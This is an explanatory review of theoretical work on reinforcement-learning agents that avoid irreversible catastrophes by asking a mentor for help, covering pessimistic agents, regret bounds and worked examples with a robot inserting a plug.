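Blockers and shields work only if a person or a program can recognise a dangerous action. A learner could instead ask an expert what to do whenever it is unsure, and act alone otherwise. Theorists, who call this expert a mentor, have proved many results about how well such learners can perform, but mostly for idealised agents that could not run on a real robot.

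### Why thorough exploration ends in ruin

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) shows what can happen to an agent without a mentor. The agent has one life and no resets, and it knows only that a computer could calculate its world's probabilities. It is asymptotically optimal if, in every such world, its expected return approaches the best still possible from its current position. This standard is lenient because an agent stuck at the bottom of a pit can meet it by doing as well as anyone could there.

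Even so, an agent that meets this standard has to try everything. Suppose a robot has pressed a button ten times without reward. In some possible world, the robot would have seen the same things so far, but the eleventh press would bring maximal reward forever. If the robot never pressed the button again, it would fall short of the optimum in that world. The same argument applies after any number of presses and to any sequence of actions, so the agent never stops retrying any sequence.

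If one of these sequences destroys the robot with probability at least ε each time, the robot's chance of surviving n tries is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.01, this is 37 per cent after 100 tries and 0.004 per cent after 1,000. The agent is therefore certain to destroy itself eventually, unless it loses the ability to do so. Cohen and colleagues call losing this ability incapacitation, because an agent that cannot reach any dangerous state has probably lost many other abilities. The proof assumes that the true world offers no way to get near-maximal reward forever, since an agent that found one could stop exploring.

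The theorem doesn't specify when the disaster will happen, and it doesn't apply to agents that are willing to give up on an option. In one of Cohen and colleagues' examples, a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. A second action either gives a reward of 1 from some unknown step onwards or never gives any reward, and the agent initially considers these two cases equally likely. Trying the second action early is worthwhile. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it will ever give a reward falls to 1 in 103, and another try isn't worth the lost reward. This agent can stop exploring, at the risk of missing a higher reward.

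*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) reduces the dilemma to a choice between two unlabeled actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. No learner can guarantee a good result here by itself, but a mentor who knows which action is good solves the problem with one answer.

### Exploring only through the mentor

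Cohen, Catt and Hutter propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves all exploration to the mentor. It assigns probabilities to possible worlds and mentor policies, and estimates how much it would learn by giving the mentor control for a while. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to hand over control. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest expected return. Its initial uncertainty is finite, so it has only a finite amount to learn, and the probability of handing over control therefore falls to zero. In the long run, Mentee's expected return is at least as high as the mentor's.

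Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee on a 10 by 10 grid with reward dispensers and traps. An agent that falls into a trap loses 30 points per step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than its mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor in about 7 per cent of steps. The other agents had no mentor, so the experiment shows the value of knowing where the traps are more than the value of Mentee's rule for asking.

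Mentee can still walk into a trap when it isn't exploring, because it may wrongly believe that a cell is safe. Cohen and colleagues claim only that its exploration is safe.

### Judging plans by the worst plausible world

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) also make the agent cautious about its own plans. The agent selects possible worlds, most probable first, until their combined probability exceeds a level β. It then picks the plan whose lowest expected return across these worlds is highest.

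Suppose a robot can press a plug into a socket hard or gently, and it considers three worlds possible. The last two columns give the expected return of each plan.

| Possible world | Probability | Press hard | Press gently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sturdy pins | 0.70 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Weak pins | 0.27 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Any contact breaks the pins | 0.03 | 0 | 0 |

An ordinary agent presses hard, because that returns 0.63 on average, compared with 0.555 for pressing gently. With β = 0.95, the pessimistic agent considers the first two worlds. The worst case is 0 for pressing hard and 0.5 for pressing gently, so it presses gently. With β = 0.98, it considers all three worlds, and both plans have a worst case of 0. The agent asks the mentor whenever every plan has a worst case of 0.

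The agent also asks the mentor when the mentor seems likely to do much better. At each step, it samples one possible world and one possible mentor policy according to their current probabilities, and calculates the mentor's return in that world. It asks the mentor if this return exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin. For example, if the mentor's return is 0.8, the agent's worst-case value is 0.5 and the margin is drawn uniformly between 0 and 2, the agent asks with a probability of 15 per cent.

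Cohen and Hutter prove that, in the long run, this agent's expected return is at least as high as the mentor's and the probability of asking falls to zero. The proof assumes that the true world and the mentor's actual policy are among the possibilities the agent considers. The guarantee compares the two returns from the agent's current position, so an agent that had already ruined itself would still satisfy it if the mentor could do no better from there. A separate result is therefore needed to show that the agent avoids ruin.

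### Events that have never happened before

That result concerns any event E that has not yet happened, such as the first bent pin. For a sufficiently pessimistic agent, the probability that it ever causes E for the first time is at most

(1 − β) / w

Here, w is the probability the agent initially assigns to a copy of the true world that behaves identically until E happens and gives no reward afterwards. The agent therefore can't rule out this copy before E happens. If β is high enough, the copy stays among the worlds the agent considers, and any plan that causes E has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent does something else or asks the mentor. If w is one in a million, limiting the risk to 1 per cent requires β = 0.99999999.

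The main advantage is that nobody has to define E or recognise it in advance, as a human or learned blocker would have to. The theorem only requires that some program could detect E within the agent's computational limits. But it applies to good novelties as well as bad ones, so the same caution can prevent the first fast insertion. It also stops protecting the pins once the mentor has bent one, because that sets a precedent.

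Pessimism doesn't make the agent simply imitate its mentor. In an example by Cohen and Hutter, the mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, although heads pays 1 and tails only 0.5. However high β is, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) applies pessimism to the KL penalty, which keeps a learner close to another policy. If that policy is an ordinary learned imitation of a trusted person, the penalty rules out only actions the person is known never to take. A pessimistic imitator also rules out actions the person might never take, which makes the penalty at least as strong as one based on the person's actual policy. In an extreme case, however, a pessimistic imitator permits no actions, and the agent may need human help indefinitely.

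### Adding up the risk

Cohen and Hutter's agent is practical only when the set of possible worlds is very simple, and their theorems don't bound the number of questions it asks in a finite run. Other researchers have proved such bounds. They usually measure regret, which here is the difference between what the mentor would achieve and what the agent achieves. Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives a regret bound for worlds with traps, but it assumes finitely many possible worlds, each with finitely many states.

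Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, allow infinitely many states. Let μₜ be the probability of getting through step t without catastrophe. The agent tries to maximise its overall chance of survival,

μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

and its regret is the mentor's chance minus its own. An agent that survives each step with probability 0.999 has only a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 steps, so a small average risk isn't good enough. The goal is for the total regret to approach zero as the length of the run, T, increases. This is possible because the agent knows T in advance and can be more careful in longer runs.

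The agent never observes its risk and learns only from the mentor's answers, so it must apply answers from one state to similar ones. Plaut and colleagues assume that if the agent in state x copies the mentor's answer from state x′, its chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step differs from the mentor's by at most L|x − x′|, for some constant L.

This assumption is not sufficient. Suppose each state is a random point on a line of length 1, divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe, and which one is safe varies between sections without any pattern. The other action carries a risk that rises from zero at the section's edges to 0.00005 in the middle, which satisfies the assumption with L = 1. If the agent asks 1,000 questions in a million steps, it never asks about at least nine-tenths of the sections, and it guesses wrong in about half of those. Its chance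 of survival is about 1 in 77,000, while the mentor always survives. Plaut and colleagues prove that every agent whose rate of asking falls to zero can face a problem like this.

They therefore also assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of states on which policies in the class can produce every possible combination of two actions. Rules of the form "move slowly up to some point and fast beyond it" have a VC dimension of 1.

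Guarantees for classes with a finite VC dimension also require the states to be partly random. *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (2025) shows why for a learner that is penalized for every question and every wrong guess. An opponent can always present the midpoint of the interval that still contains the boundary. Each answer halves the interval, but the next guess is no better than chance. In Plaut and colleagues' setting, mistakes close to an earlier answer carry only a small penalty, and they show that some classes remain learnable even against such an opponent. It is an open question whether this is true of all classes with a finite VC dimension.

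### Asking on a line

In both papers by Plaut and colleagues, a standard learning method weights the candidate policies by how well they predict the mentor's answers, and proposes an action. The agent takes that action if the mentor has already recommended it in a state within distance ε of the current one, and otherwise asks the mentor. It also asks at random moments to improve its proposals.

For example, let the state be the plug's distance from the socket, between 0 and 1. The mentor moves fast above 0.45 and slowly below it, and ε is 0.1.

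| State | Proposal | Nearest earlier answer with that action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | Fast | None | Asks, and the mentor answers "fast" |
| 0.74 | Fast | 0.80 | Moves fast, correctly |
| 0.20 | Fast | 0.80 | Asks, and the mentor answers "slow" |
| 0.28 | Slow | 0.20 | Moves slowly, correctly |
| 0.50 | Fast | 0.80 | Asks, and the mentor answers "fast" |
| 0.42 | Fast | 0.50 | Moves fast, wrongly |

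The mistake at 0.42 adds a risk of at most 0.08L because the agent used an answer from a state 0.08 away. The distance rule limits the risk from each mistake in this way, while the learning method keeps mistakes rare.

The distance rule also can't cause many questions here. When the mentor confirms a proposal, the new answer is more than 0.1 from every earlier answer with the same action, which can happen at most ten times per action on this line. The mentor contradicts a proposal only when the learning method has made a mistake, which is rare.

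ε has to shrink as runs get longer. On a line, Plaut and colleagues set it to 1/√T in the 2025 paper, and the agent asks roughly T^(3/4) questions. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the number of mistakes grows as T^(1/4) while the regret from each shrinks as T^(−1/2), so total regret shrinks as T^(−1/4). Over a million steps, the agent asks about 32,000 questions, or 3 per cent of steps. The 2024 version reduces the risk faster, as T^(−1/3), but needs about 100,000 questions.

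These rates get much worse when a state takes more numbers to describe. With ten numbers instead of one, the 2025 formula gives about 530,000 questions in a million steps. The rate would not fall to one question in ten steps until T reached 10²².

### Earning reward when errors are permanent

The 2024 paper covers only the chance of catastrophe. In the sequel, the agent must also earn reward, and its actions determine, possibly permanently, which states it can reach later. Plaut and colleagues compare two separate runs from the same starting point, one by the agent and one by the mentor. If the mentor's first action leads to lasting high reward and the agent's leads to lasting low reward, the agent's regret grows with every remaining step. This test is much stricter than Cohen and Hutter's, which compares returns only from the state the agent has reached.

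The proof divides the regret into the reward the agent loses by being in worse states than the mentor would have reached, and the reward it loses by acting worse than the mentor would in those states. With rewards between 0 and 1, leaving the mentor's path can reduce the total reward by at most about T. If an algorithm's total regret is at most R in a version of the catastrophe problem that adds up the risks, its regret here is at most (T + 1)R. On a line, R shrinks as T^(−1/4), so the regret here grows as T^(3/4). The average loss per step then approaches zero as T^(−1/4), and the rate of asking also approaches zero. The similarity assumption now has to cover what happens next as well, so that the mentor's answers from two nearby states would lead to similar outcomes.

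Plaut and colleagues believe that this is the first such guarantee for worlds with infinitely many states and irreversible errors.

### What the mentor has to provide

These guarantees don't make an agent safe if its mentor is unsafe. A mentor with a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe at each step will almost certainly fail within 10,000 steps. An agent that fails equally often has no regret. Plaut and colleagues write that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to abandon an application that has none.

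The mentor doesn't have to be the best at the task. Plaut and colleagues guarantee only that the agent performs at the mentor's level, but Kosoy's agent can approach the best possible reward if the mentor always acts safely and has some chance of choosing the best action. This condition is similar to the coverage that jump-starting requires of a guide.

Bad answers from an expert can be worse than no answers. In simulations for *Bayesian Decision Making around Experts* (2025), an expert that was usually wrong at random gave the learner no benefit in the worst case. An expert that usually misled the learner on purpose increased the learner's regret, because the learner mistook its environment for a different one.

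A mentor can prevent dangers that a human blocker would miss. Cohen and colleagues point out that people may avoid some dangerous sequences of actions simply because the sequences are complicated and unfamiliar. They might not see the danger if an agent proposed one. But a mentor, like a human blocker, has to respond before the agent acts, which rules out many fast tasks.

### Similar states and heavy computation

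Whether the similarity assumption holds depends on how the agent represents its situation. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray, where sizes of 3 mm and 3.1 mm usually carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a representation based on size alone would violate the assumption, and a better one would have to place the two spots far apart. The same problem arises with a plug when a tenth of a millimetre decides whether its pins enter the holes.

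The agent needs exact distances to earlier states, but it doesn't need to know L or construct the representation itself. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody knows how to build. If the detector classifies an unfamiliar state as familiar, the agent may act without asking when it most needs an answer, and the guarantee no longer holds.

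Their algorithm also must keep a weight for every candidate policy. The 2024 paper's upper limit on the number of candidates is about 170 billion for a million steps on a line and a policy class with VC dimension 2. Plaut and colleagues say the 2025 algorithm is not ready for practical use. They suggest that starting with recorded data could greatly reduce the number of questions, because the agent would no longer have to cover the whole space by asking.

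### Asking too late, or having nobody to ask

*When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) takes a more practical approach without such guarantees. The agent learns to detect and avoid states from which it can't recover, and asks for help if it enters one anyway. In simulated control tasks, it needed less practice and fewer interventions than existing methods. The approach works when a person can undo the damage, for example by picking up an object that a robot arm has pushed off a table, but it would not help if the object broke.

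*Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) considers an agent that has no mentor but can decline to act. If its inputs come independently from a fixed distribution, its average regret can still approach zero. This is impossible if every input is far from anything familiar, because the agent has no safe way to find out where acting would help. Declining to act must also be safe, which it isn't for, say, a car in the middle of a bend.
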